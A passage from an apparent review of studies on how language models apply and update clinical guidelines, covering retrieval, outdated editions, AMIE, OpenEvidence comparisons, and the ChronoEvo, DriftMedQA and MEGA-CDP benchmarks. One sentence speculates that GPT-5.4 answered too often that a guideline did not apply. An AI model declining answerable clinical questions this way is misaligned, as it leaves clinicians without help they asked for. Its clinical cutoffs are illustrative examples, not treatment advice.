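| Delayed an urgent step or made it conditional | 1.58% | 1.04% |
| Applied the wrong subgroup, cutoff or contraindication | 1.99% | 0.82% |
| Omitted a secondary check or supportive measure | 2.55% | 0.96% |

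About a quarter of the failures with the full document came from getting a subgroup, cutoff or contraindication wrong. In one vignette, a patient had had joint pain from suspected late Lyme disease for more than four weeks. At that stage the guidance calls for only an IgG antibody test. With the excerpt the model ordered that test alone, but with the full document it added an IgM antibody test. In another vignette, a woman's blood counts kept falling more than 72 hours after a caesarean delivery. According to the document, this rules out uncomplicated HELLP syndrome, a complication of pregnancy, and points to leukaemia. The model diagnosed HELLP or a related clotting disorder, apparently because she had recently given birth, and did not consider leukaemia.

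An excerpt can also leave out something the patient needs. For a patient with Crohn's disease and a draining fistula, the model had only the section on tests. It ordered every required scan but omitted the antibiotics, which were in the treatment section. The splitting problem can therefore occur even with a carefully prepared excerpt. Gemini 3.8 Flash sorted the errors into the four groups and no clinician checked its work, so the shares are approximate.

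The overall scores also call for caution. The model judge matched physicians' ratings on 89% of 200 plans, but the researchers had tuned its instructions on the same plans, and the physicians saw an initial machine rating before giving their own. The scoring penalizes omissions more than unnecessary tests, which favours exhaustive plans. This may partly explain why nine primary care physicians reached only 50.5% adherence on their own, and 70.0% after reading a plan from Gemini 3 Flash. Another possible reason is that more than half of those cases belonged in a hospital or a specialist's clinic. All seven models come from Google, and none belongs to the largest class of Gemini models, so the results don't show how the strongest models of December 2026 would perform.

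### The wrong edition is worse than none

Bergamaschi and colleagues also compared two dated versions of the American edition and wrote 630 vignettes in which an update changed the right answer. In one, a 57-year-old man has slightly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Earlier guidance recommended medication for such patients only if their risk was at least 10%, but the 2025 American guideline lowered the cutoff to 7.5%, so he should now start medication.

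Without any source, the seven models averaged 70.9% adherence on these cases. Web search added 4.6 points and the updated document added 15.0. When the researchers supplied the superseded document, every model did worse than with no document. The models tend to follow the text they receive, which makes retrieval useful but also means that an outdated hospital library could make a model's advice worse.

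The same thing happened when guidelines differed by country. The researchers wrote 731 pairs of vignettes on which the American and international editions disagree. One describes a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 4.5%. The American edition recommends a statin for diabetic patients of her age regardless of calculated risk, whereas the international edition, following NICE, routinely offers one only from a risk of 10%. Without sources, the models scored 11.1 points higher on the American versions. They sometimes used British terms, such as 999 for an ambulance, while applying American criteria. Giving them the matching edition raised adherence on the international cases by 18.9 points, and giving them the other region's edition sharply lowered it on both sets of cases. Even with the right edition, the models averaged only 77.0% on the international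 cases and 82.4% on the American ones.

### AMIE: planning treatment from whole guidelines

Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) does not split guidelines into passages. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with two parts. One talks with the patient by text and keeps a running summary of the case. The other plans the patient's care using a library of 627 documents, 527 from NICE and 100 from BMJ Best Practice.

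The library is about five times longer than the planning model can read at once, so AMIE first selects the relevant documents. A model writes a short abstract of each document in advance, emphasising the patients, symptoms, tests and treatments it covers, and the system indexes the documents by title and abstract. For a new case, AMIE generates up to five search queries and loads the best matches in full, about six documents on average, as text that keeps the original headings, lists and tables. If a patient with two illnesses needs advice from two guidelines, AMIE can read both together.

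AMIE then drafts four plans in parallel. For each, it analyses the patient's case, sets the goals of care, and lists tests and treatments with a citation for each. Finally, it merges the drafts into one plan. The developers aimed for the whole process to take no more than a minute, so that the plan keeps up with the conversation. Software restricts the citations to a permitted set of values, which prevents AMIE from inventing a reference, but AMIE can still cite a real guideline for a claim that the guideline does not support.

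Reading whole documents keeps recommendations together with their exceptions, but it may make the answers worse. In the BMJ Best Practice results, all seven of those later Gemini models did better with condensed excerpts.

Palepu and colleagues tested AMIE on 100 fictional patients, played over text chat by actors they had trained. Each patient had three visits with AMIE and three with one of 21 primary care physicians, who could use the same library as AMIE. Specialists rated the plans without knowing which came from AMIE. They judged that its treatments followed the guidelines in 89%, 91% and 93% of cases at the three visits, compared with 75%, 76% and 81% for the physicians. They also rated AMIE's treatment plans sufficiently precise more often, in 94% of cases against 67% at the first visit. AMIE's plans were more often appropriate overall at the first visit (88% against 74%), but the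 difference was not significant at the later visits.

The comparison favored AMIE in several ways. Each case came from a pair of documents in its library. The physicians worked in India and Canada, where NICE does not set the usual standard of care. The consultations were typed, and few doctors manage patients entirely that way. AMIE also had its library in every consultation, so it's unclear how much of its lead came from retrieval.

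A separate test of 600 questions about medicines compared answers with and without access to drug reference texts, and both AMIE and the physicians improved with access. But the researchers had selected questions that Gemini could answer correctly only with the relevant text, so some of AMIE's improvement came from how the questions were chosen. Even with the texts, AMIE answered 73.8% of the easier questions correctly and the physicians 67.4%.

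*Nature* published the study in June 2026. A summary from Nature Asia repeats the researchers' view that AMIE needs more work before it is ready for clinical care. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a 2026 study from real outpatient primary care that supports this view. In that study, the physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI.

### Search tools that doctors already use

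Many doctors already use retrieval through commercial products. The best known is OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions with references to medical literature. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that American physicians send it more than a million questions a day. Independent tests of these products have produced conflicting results.

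In late 2025, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues) compared OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. The comparison used 500 licensing exam questions and 500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI created with doctors.

| System | Examination questions | HealthBench |
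|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

The researchers suggest that retrieval can make answers worse when a tool fetches the wrong material or integrates it badly, although they could not inspect either product to confirm this. Neither set of questions focuses on recent guidance, where retrieval should help most. Examination questions mostly test settled knowledge, and HealthBench also gives credit for communication and for asking about missing context, which matter less in a reference tool for doctors. GPT-4.1 did the scoring, and because it is also an OpenAI model, this may have favoured GPT-5.

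The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 with an added comparison on real clinical questions. Two outside experts told JMIR that this comparison was the study's most compelling part. OpenEvidence objected that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence declined.

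Feng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the same month. They took 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence and had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system wrote them. The answers came from OpenEvidence and from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all three with web search. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won, by 21.1 points. OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 38.8 points, on the quality of its sources.

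OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, though the researchers were independent of the company. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. In the main comparison, the physicians saw the answers without citations, so they had to judge the sources from what the text mentioned. The results were similar among physicians who did see the citations. Every system tended to win on accuracy when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter answer.

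The choice of questions may explain part of the conflict. According to Feng and colleagues, a competing study that favoured general models took its questions from an organisation's ChatGPT system and relied on 12 physicians at one institution. Each kind of product did best on questions from its own users. Doctors may well ask each kind different questions, for example looking up a dose in one and reasoning through a complicated case in the other.

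Smaller studies are also divided. In a blinded comparison across several hospitals, *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* found that specialists rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking above OpenEvidence and a certified medical product called Prof. Valmed. *Battle of the Bots* put 126 questions on bone and joint infections to 15 tools, and OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot performed best. On a question about risk factors for infection after a fracture, most of the tools chose more familiar conditions, such as diabetes, instead of smoking. The relevant guideline names smoking, with full agreement among its experts but weak evidence. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of eleven evaluations, found that OpenEvidence performed best on structured questions based on guidelines and was less consistent on complex cases.

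OpenEvidence's references, at least, appear to be real. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 citations in the tool's answers to 150 prompts. They found attribution errors in three abstracts but no confirmed fabrications. They did not check whether the references support the claims they are cited for. Feng and colleagues asked physicians which answer would be easier to verify, but did not ask them to verify it. To check guideline citations properly, a reviewer would need to open each cited recommendation and confirm that it is still in force, that it covers the patient, and that the answer has not turned a weak recommendation into an instruction.

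## Recognising that advice has changed and acting on the change

A model that has the current guideline in its prompt still has to turn the text into advice. Often it also has an older recommendation, learned in training or copied from a patient's notes, and has to work out what changed and leave out whatever no longer applies.

A Spanish guideline on rectal cancer changed its advice on avoiding surgery between 2021 and 2025. Treatment before surgery sometimes removes every detectable trace of the tumour, which doctors call a clinical complete response. Patients with this response may be able to skip the operation and have regular checks instead, which is called watch-and-wait. The 2021 edition did not formally recommend watch-and-wait and reserved it for clinical trials and individually selected patients. Under the 2025 edition, doctors should present it as an option to patients with a well-documented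 complete response, because the results are comparable to those of surgery. Guan and colleagues quote both versions, which come from the guideline histories that other researchers later used to build ChronoEvo, a test of how models handle such changes.

Here are three invented answers that get this revision partly right:

| Answer | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Doctors can now offer watch-and-wait when a rectal tumour responds to treatment." | Drops the condition that the response is complete and well documented |
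| "After a well-documented complete response, watch-and-wait is now preferred to surgery." | States the wrong strength, because the guideline only calls it an option |
| "After a well-documented complete response, patients can now choose watch-and-wait within a clinical trial." | Keeps a restriction from 2021 |

All three answers recognise the revision, since they reflect a move towards watch-and-wait, but none fully incorporates it. The answer that drops the condition is probably the most dangerous, because a patient whose tumour had only shrunk might forgo an operation to remove the rest. A model can also add a new test but keep an old threshold. For example, it might answer a question about the 2024 Korean obesity guideline by advising doctors to measure the patient's waist, but still exclude anyone with a body mass index below 25.

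### Building a test from 1,709 revisions

Zeng and colleagues designed ChronoEvo to measure how often models make such errors. Of the 1,266 direct revisions they had confirmed in Guan and colleagues' histories, 379 had usable full text for both editions. They gave GPT-5 both editions, up to 120,000 characters of each, and asked it to list the changes in clinical advice. They told it to ignore rewording, background and evidence summaries, and not to count extra detail alone as a change. GPT-5 listed 1,849 candidate changes.

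GPT-5 then checked every candidate against the two texts in a separate step. The older guideline had to support the stated old recommendation and the newer guideline the new one. Both had to concern the same or a directly comparable question, the advice had to differ, and the difference had to matter clinically. The 1,709 revisions that passed come from 275 guideline histories and fall into 12 kinds:

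| Kind of revision | Number | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 541 | The newer guideline gives advice that the older one lacked |
| Diagnostic change | 177 | Diagnostic criteria or tests |
| Procedural change | 164 | When or how to carry out a procedure |
| Dose or schedule | 152 | Amount, frequency, duration or timing of treatment |
| Strength or certainty | 149 | How firm the advice is, or how good its evidence is |
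| Threshold | 116 | The cutoff for a decision |
| Population expansion | 104 | The advice covers more patients |
| Monitoring | 76 | Follow-up and surveillance |
| Removal | 75 | The newer guideline withdraws advice without replacing it |
| Replacement | 73 | Different advice takes the place of the old |
| Population restriction | 65 | The advice covers fewer patients |
| Other | 17 | Anything else of clinical substance |

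Nearly a third of the changes in ChronoEvo are additions, where there is little or no old advice to discard. The multiple-choice questions in TempoMed-Bench excluded cases where the newer guideline only filled a gap, and the checks used for those questions gave lower scores to cases where only the strength of a recommendation had changed. ChronoEvo therefore covers much that the earlier test left out.

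Zeng and colleagues tested models under three conditions:

- **Closed-book:** the model receives only the clinical topic and has to give the current recommendation.
- **Prior-only:** it also receives the earlier recommendation and its year.
- **Full-evidence:** it receives the earlier recommendation, passages from the newer guideline and both years, with an instruction to update the recommendation.

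The main results all come from the full-evidence condition, in which the model doesn't have to recall or retrieve anything. GPT-5's extracted version of the new recommendation served as the answer key, so no prompt included it.

GPT-5 also judged the answers, without being shown which kind of revision each one involved. It scored recognition, full incorporation and clinical correctness. Clinical correctness requires only that the answer is consistent with the new recommendation. It also recorded whether an answer kept superseded advice and whether it mixed incompatible parts of the two versions.

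As an initial check that the new text had any effect, the researchers measured word overlap. They used token F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two texts share most of their words, and calculated a "revision gain" for each answer:

gain = F1(answer, new recommendation) − F1(old recommendation, new recommendation)

A model that repeats the old recommendation has a gain of zero. Qwen3-4B, the small open model from Alibaba that the researchers studied in most detail, had an average gain of 0.276 and a positive gain for 90.2% of revisions, so it did use the new text. However, copying phrases from the supplied passages would also raise the score, which measures word overlap and barely changes when "should" is replaced with "may".

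### Scores with the new guidance supplied

These are the judged results for nine of the 14 models:

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Phi-4 (December 2024) | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B (March 2025) | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (April 2025) | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
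| Qwen3-32B (April 2025) | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| MedGemma 27B (May 2025) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Zeng and colleagues emphasise the gap between recognition and full incorporation, which was 32.3 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 20.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model they tested. All 14 models had a gap, as the definitions would lead us to expect, because an answer that contains every part of a revision must also reflect that something changed. The size of the gap is more informative. Assuming every complete answer was also counted as recognising the revision, Qwen3-4B fully incorporated about 64% of the revisions it recognised, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 79%.

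Larger models in the same family did not significantly narrow the gap between recognising revisions and fully incorporating them. Qwen3-32B's gap was 1.5 points smaller than Qwen3-4B's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger. This small change understates the benefit of a larger model, because Qwen3-32B fully incorporated 4.7 points more of the revisions (2.2 to 7.2) and also recognised more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol left 22.1% of revisions incomplete, compared with 41.5% for Qwen3-4B. Medical training didn't provide a clear advantage, since MedGemma 27B scored below Phi-4, a general model.

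Even GPT-5.6 Sol's 77.9% on ChronoEvo is well below the 96.2% adherence that Gemini 3.8 Flash reached when Bergamaschi and colleagues gave it the relevant excerpt, but the two tasks are different. A treatment plan needs only the parts of a recommendation that apply to one patient, whereas ChronoEvo has no patient cases and requires models to state the full recommendation with all its conditions. Its scores are most relevant when a model summarises an update for clinicians or rewrites a hospital protocol, because other people will then apply what the model wrote.

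### Which revisions went wrong

Replacements had the lowest rate of full incorporation. Qwen3-4B's answers recognised 69 of the 73 replacements but fully incorporated only 30 (41.1%). Removals had the highest rate, 72.0%, perhaps because an answer has less to cover when a guideline withdraws advice without replacing it.

The 41.1% accurately describes 73 revisions, but it's weak evidence that replacements are generally the hardest kind. Across all 12 kinds of revision, the variation in full incorporation was not statistically significant (P = 0.068, against the usual limit of 0.05). When Zeng and colleagues compared the kinds in pairs and corrected for the number of comparisons, only the difference between replacements and removals remained significant. When they adjusted for the length of the texts, the similarity of the old and new wording, and the years between editions, replacements and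 changes of strength still did worse than additions, but neither result was significant after correction.

The evidence on outdated content is stronger. The share of answers that kept superseded advice did differ significantly between kinds of revision (P = 0.021):

| Kind of revision | Answers that kept outdated content |
|---|---|
| Strength or certainty | 10.7% |
| Population expansion | 10.6% |
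| Population restriction | 9.2% |
| Addition | 3.0% |

After adjustment and correction, the odds that a model kept the old advice were 4.4 times as high for changes of strength as for additions. They were about 3.5 times as high for both kinds of population change and 2.6 times as high for procedural changes, and all four results were significant. But an addition involves little old advice that a model could keep, so almost any other kind of revision should look worse by comparison. The analysis doesn't show that changes of strength are harder than, say, changes of dose. The numbers are also small, since the 10.7% for changes of strength represents 16 answers.

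Outdated content was a minor problem overall. Qwen3-4B kept some in 5.9% of its answers, while 41.5% were incomplete, so at least six in seven of the incomplete answers had some other fault. Common faults were minor omissions, missing qualifiers that changed the meaning, the wrong strength, the wrong group of patients, and revisions only partly carried out. Qwen3-4B had the new text in its prompt and mainly left things out, whereas models in TempoMed-Bench worked from memory, and GPT-5's errors there were mostly outdated advice.

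Long recommendations were particularly difficult. An increase of one standard deviation in the length of the new recommendation roughly halved the odds of full incorporation, while the same increase in its similarity to the old one raised the odds by 65%. Both associations were clear. The researchers had asked for a direct and concise recommendation, and they limited Qwen3-4B to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Some omissions may therefore come from the request to be brief rather than from difficulty with revisions. Researchers could test this fairly by repeating the questions with an instruction to include every condition.

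The study tried a different instruction, which told Qwen3-4B to give the updated evidence priority over older, conflicting advice:

| Outcome | Standard prompt | Priority instruction | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 90.8% | 91.7% | +0.9 (−0.4 to +2.3) |
| Clinically correct | 80.2% | 82.6% | +2.4 (+0.7 to +4.0) |
| Fully incorporated | 58.5% | 59.3% | +0.8 (−1.1 to +2.7) |
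| Kept outdated content | 5.9% | 4.3% | −1.6 (−2.6 to −0.6) |
| Mixed old and new | 4.5% | 2.7% | −1.8 (−2.7 to −0.9) |

Instructing the model which source to trust reduced outdated content by about a quarter and made slightly more answers clinically correct. The change in how many answers fully incorporated the new advice was small enough to be chance. That makes sense if most failures are omissions, because the instruction doesn't tell the model to give a fuller answer. It is easy to add to a prompt and probably worth including, but it mainly reduces outdated content, which is the smaller part of the problem.

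### How many incomplete answers were wrong

An answer can omit part of a revision without misleading anyone. To find out how often the omissions mattered, an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon assessed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers without seeing GPT-5's verdicts. They worked separately and then settled disagreements by discussion. They found that 277 answers recognised the revision, 238 were clinically correct and 156 fully incorporated the new guidance.

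The physicians judged 61 (42.4%) of the 144 incomplete answers clinically incorrect and the other 83 acceptable. Since most incomplete answers were acceptable, Qwen3-4B's 41.5% does not measure the share of its advice that would harm patients. Full incorporation is a strict standard, but answers that met it were almost never wrong. The physicians judged 62 of the 300 answers clinically incorrect, and only one of those was complete.

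The sample was deliberately weighted towards replacements, changes of strength and some other kinds of change, so its percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. Two surgeons also cannot cover the range of specialties in 275 guideline histories. They agreed with each other on whether the answer fully incorporated the change in 88.0% of cases, and GPT-5 agreed with their final verdicts in 85.3%. GPT-5 was more lenient, passing 57.3% of these answers as complete compared with the physicians' 52.0%.

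A bigger concern is that GPT-5 selected the guideline pairs, extracted the revisions, checked its own extractions and judged the answers. If it put an incidental detail into an answer key, it could then penalise a model for leaving that detail out. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge all of Qwen3-4B's answers again, and the gap was 31.4 points instead of 32.3, so a quirk in GPT-5's judging is unlikely to be the main explanation. This second round of judging doesn't test the answer keys, because GPT-5.6 Sol and the physicians both used the ones GPT-5 wrote. Both judges also come from OpenAI, so they might have favoured the GPT-5.6 models in the comparison.

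The results describe the models' answers, not the process that produced them. "Recognised the revision but failed to act on it" suggests that a model first detects a change and then fails to apply it. But a model that made no use of the old recommendation, and summarised the new passage but left out one condition, would get the same scores. Zeng and colleagues say that their data don't establish an internal mechanism. Developers would probably need different remedies for a problem with summarising and a problem with replacing old advice.

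### Testing models with invented revisions

Real revisions are laborious to collect and check. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, wrote the outdated advice themselves. They took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines that were current in February 2025 and altered each to make an incompatible "pseudo-outdated" version. They changed the strength of the advice in 53 pairs, the treatment in 46, a diagnostic threshold in 42, the way of delivering care in 32, and the patients or circumstances covered in 22. For example, one kind of alteration moves the cutoff for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, between 6.5% and 7.0%.

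Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, also one of the seven models tested, then wrote each version into 11 patient scenarios. One was neutral, and each of the others added a factor that might sway the answer, such as the patient's own diagnosis or financial circumstances. The resulting benchmark, DriftMedQA, has 4,290 scenarios, and the models had to endorse or reject the advice in each.

The main score is the average of the share of current recommendations a model endorses and the share of altered ones it rejects. A model that approved everything would score 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored highest at 65%. It endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the altered ones. Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, endorsed 92% and rejected 27.8%. Both models' high endorsement rates for current recommendations came mainly from a tendency to approve most advice, whether current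 or altered.

The opposite tendency, rejecting most advice, can look like good judgement. Ministral 8B, a small model that Mistral released in October 2024, rejected 80% of the altered recommendations, more than any other model. But its average score across altered and current recommendations was below the 60% of Qwen2.5-72B, which came third, so it must also have rejected at least about 60% of the current recommendations.

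A further measure, the internal knowledge conflict ratio, compares a model's replies to the two versions of the same recommendation:

conflict ratio = pairs where the model endorses both versions ÷ pairs where it endorses at least one

Ministral 8B had the lowest ratio, 0.34, again partly because it seldom endorsed anything. Larger models did not reliably do better, and Qwen2.5-72B contradicted itself more often than its 7B version on most kinds of change. Conflicts were most common when the change was to how care is delivered (0.55 on average) or to the treatment (0.53).

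Wu and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was retrieval, in which they gave each model the two closest matches from a library of the 195 current recommendations. The right recommendation was among them 92% of the time. Retrieval raised endorsement of current advice in every model they tried it on, but it made two small models worse at rejecting altered advice. The conflict ratio of Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, rose from 0.45 to 0.70. The researchers suspect an interaction between the retrieved text and what the model had already learned. A simpler possibility is that an altered recommendation closely resembles the genuine one retrieved with it, and a weak model treats that resemblance as support for the altered version.

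The other remedy was direct preference optimisation, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. The researchers trained three small models until they could distinguish all 195 genuine recommendations from their altered versions. Training alone barely lowered Llama 3 8B's conflict ratio, to 0.43. Training combined with retrieval lowered the ratio to 0.26 for Llama 3 8B and 0.10 for Ministral 8B, and gave all three models their best average scores.

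These gains came under favourable conditions, because the library and the training data both contained the exact recommendations in the test. The remaining errors are probably the more useful finding, since the models had learned every pair perfectly and still misjudged some of the same recommendations in patient scenarios.

Unlike real revisions, invented ones let researchers change a single detail, make sure the two versions conflict, and produce as many examples of each kind as they need. DriftMedQA is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model can detect a wrong threshold or treatment in advice that otherwise looks right.

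The benchmark cannot show that a model remembers old guidelines, because the altered recommendations were not taken from earlier editions. When Wu and colleagues published the work at a conference in November 2025, they named the benchmark ConflictMedQA and changed "outdated" recommendations to "incorrect" ones in the abstract, which is more accurate. The mix of alterations also reflects the researchers' choices rather than how guidelines change, and some altered recommendations may match what another society recommends.

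Invented evidence can also test whether a model follows a supplied text when it shouldn't, which ChronoEvo does not test. Mo (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested models with counterfactual medical evidence and concluded that they "arguably overemphasize" faithfulness over safety. ChronoEvo rewards a model for adopting everything in the supplied passage, which is right when the passage comes from a genuine revision. But a model that always did this would also pass on a forged or mistaken update in full.

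## Following a guideline's decision steps for a particular patient

ChronoEvo did not test whether models can apply a recommendation to a patient. To do this, a model has to find the relevant facts in the case, compare each one with the guideline's conditions and reach the right conclusion.

### From guideline text to a decision pathway

WHO's 2024 hepatitis B guideline bases treatment on age, viral DNA and the liver enzyme ALT, with its separate limits for men and women. A programmer can redraw this recommendation as a tree. Each branching point is a yes-or-no condition, and each answer leads to another condition or to a conclusion. A decision pathway is one route from the top of the tree to a conclusion. Here are the routes for two 36-year-olds with identical blood results:

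| Condition | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 12 or over? | Yes | Yes |
| More than 2,000 units of viral DNA? | Yes (3,000) | Yes (3,000) |
| Female? | Yes | No |
| ALT above the limit for that sex? | Yes (25, limit 19) | No (25, limit 30) |
| Conclusion | Treat | No treatment on these grounds |

The man may still qualify under another part of the guideline, which a full tree would include. Even this small tree has six routes. Two end early with a "no" on age or viral DNA, and the other four come from the two possible ALT results for each sex.

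Programmers have been turning guidelines into executable rules for decades. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to specialised computer languages from the 1990s, such as the Arden Syntax. More recently, *MedDM* (Li, Shi and Meng, 2023) converted flowcharts from medical publications into 1,202 decision trees that a language model can follow.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues built MEGA-CDP, a benchmark from August 2026, from the text of 2,274 guidelines in English and Chinese, leaving out those that consist mainly of flowcharts. As *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, they instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to turn each guideline into a decision tree that tests one fact about the patient at each branching point, uses only criteria from the text, and quotes the sentences that support each step. Listing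 every route through the resulting trees produced 42,353 pathways. Half have six conditions or fewer, and the longest has 62.

GPT-5.2 then wrote a vignette for each pathway, choosing a specific value wherever the guideline gives a range. The researchers told it to add nothing beyond the pathway, so the vignettes contain little besides the relevant facts, unlike most real medical records. The researchers checked material from 500 guidelines, partly with a language model, and found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the pathways and 1% of the vignettes.

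### Correct decisions and correct steps

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on 7,458 cases from 440 of the guidelines. The models always had the guideline text, so they did not need to remember or retrieve it. In one version they also received the whole vignette, and had to list their steps and give a conclusion. In the other they knew only the purpose of the consultation, and had to ask a simulated patient yes-or-no questions, one at a time. These are the results for six of the models, where a lower pathway cost means that the steps were closer to the reference pathway:

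| Model | Correct, whole case | Cost, whole case | Correct, asking | Cost, asking | Dialogues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 75.4% | 32.4% | 45.4% | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 63.1% | 28.4% | 23.7% | 67.4% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 65.1% | 44.6% | 28.7% | 65.3% | 78.2% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B (2026) | 66.7% | 42.4% | 35.1% | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | 75.8% | 41.2% | 26.6% | 63.7% | 95.4% |
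| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 62.1% | 34.7% | 25.6% | 61.0% | 99.8% |

When given the whole case, GPT-5.4 followed the reference steps most closely of all 16 models but reached the wrong conclusion more than a third of the time. Qwen3-235B reached the correct conclusion most often, though it followed the steps much less closely. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage in matching the steps because its sister model, GPT-5.2, wrote the reference pathways and could have divided up a guideline in a similar way. Its low accuracy is harder to explain. The instructions allowed models to answer that the guideline did not apply, and a cautious model may have given that answer too often.

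Baichuan-M3 is a medical version of Qwen3-235B, with extra training on clinical decision-making. It reached more correct conclusions than Qwen3-235B when it had to question patients, so the training may have helped it to do this, but its conclusions were worse than Qwen3-235B's when it was given the whole case.

Accuracy fell by 40.5 points on average when models had to ask for the facts. Unfinished dialogues explain only part of this drop. If the researchers counted unfinished dialogues as wrong, GPT-5.4 was right in about 32% of those it completed, still well below Claude's 46%. The simulated patient may also have lowered the scores. When the vignette didn't contain an answer, the patient had to invent one that fitted the case. A model that asked about something outside the reference pathway could therefore reach a conclusion that was right for the invented details but wrong by the answer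 key. The simulated patient also couldn't say "I don't know" or volunteer useful information, as real patients can.

### How the pathway cost works

GPT-5.4 Mini compares every reference step with every step the model gave and scores each pair from 1 to 5, based on whether the two steps make the same decision about the same facts. The researchers average five rounds of scoring, rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, and subtract it from 1 to get a distance. Equivalent steps have a distance near 0.

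A method called dynamic time warping then aligns the two lists. The alignment has to begin with both first steps, end with both last steps and never go backwards in either list. Every step needs a partner, but one step can have several. The method chooses the alignment with the smallest total distance, and the pathway cost is the average distance along it:

cost = total distance of the aligned pairs ÷ number of aligned pairs

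Suppose the reference steps are A, B and C, and the model gives only A and C. The distances are:

| Reference step | Distance to the model's A | Distance to the model's C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The two A's must be matched with each other, as must the two C's. Step B, which the model left out, is matched to the model's C because that is slightly closer than the model's A. The average distance is (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.2)/3 = 0.33. If the model had included B at a distance of 0.1, the average would have been (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.13.

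Two people also compared 200 pairs of model pathways and chose the one in each pair that was closer to the reference. The lower-cost pathway matched their choice 90% of the time, the same rate at which they agreed with each other. GPT-5.4 still had the lowest cost on whole cases when the researchers replaced the judge with Qwen3-8B or a simpler measure of text similarity.

### Whether a different order is a mistake

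The cost treats the order of the steps as part of the guideline. Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025), in *CancerGUIDE*, a test of lung cancer decisions, use a measure that ignores order. They divide the number of steps that appear in both pathways by the number that appear in either. The two measures can disagree sharply. In this invented example, matching steps are 0.1 apart and all others 0.8:

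| Model's steps (reference: A, B, C) | Pathway cost | Shared steps |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.10 | 100% |
| A, X, B, C | 0.28 | 75% |
| A, C | 0.33 | 67% |
| B, A, C | 0.57 | 100% |

Swapping two questions costs much more than leaving one out, although an omission is usually more dangerous.

In many guidelines, the order of the steps is arbitrary. A doctor can check a hepatitis patient's ALT before or after the viral DNA and reach the same decision. When a guideline requires several criteria together, GPT-5.2 was told to write them as a sequence, so the reference order sometimes reflects the model's choice rather than the guideline's. The people who checked the cost metric compared pathways with this same reference, so their agreement doesn't show that the order matters clinically.

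The order of steps sometimes matters. A doctor should rule out an emergency before taking a full family history, and should check a patient's kidneys before ordering a scan with a dye that could damage them. Chen and colleagues also told the models to ask questions strictly in the guideline's order, so a model that asked them out of order was at least failing to follow an instruction. But the models were given only the guideline text and not the tree, and the text didn't show which order GPT-5.2 had chosen for criteria that belong together. A fairer measure would penalise a change of order only when one step depends on another.

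The order of the steps is probably not the main reason for the high mismatch scores. The researchers calculated an alternative score in which position accounts for only about a sixth of the distance between steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score when asking questions fell from 55.9% to 46.6%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 67.4% to 60.4%. Most of the mismatch remained, though the comparison is rough because the alternative score differs in other ways too.

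### What written steps reveal

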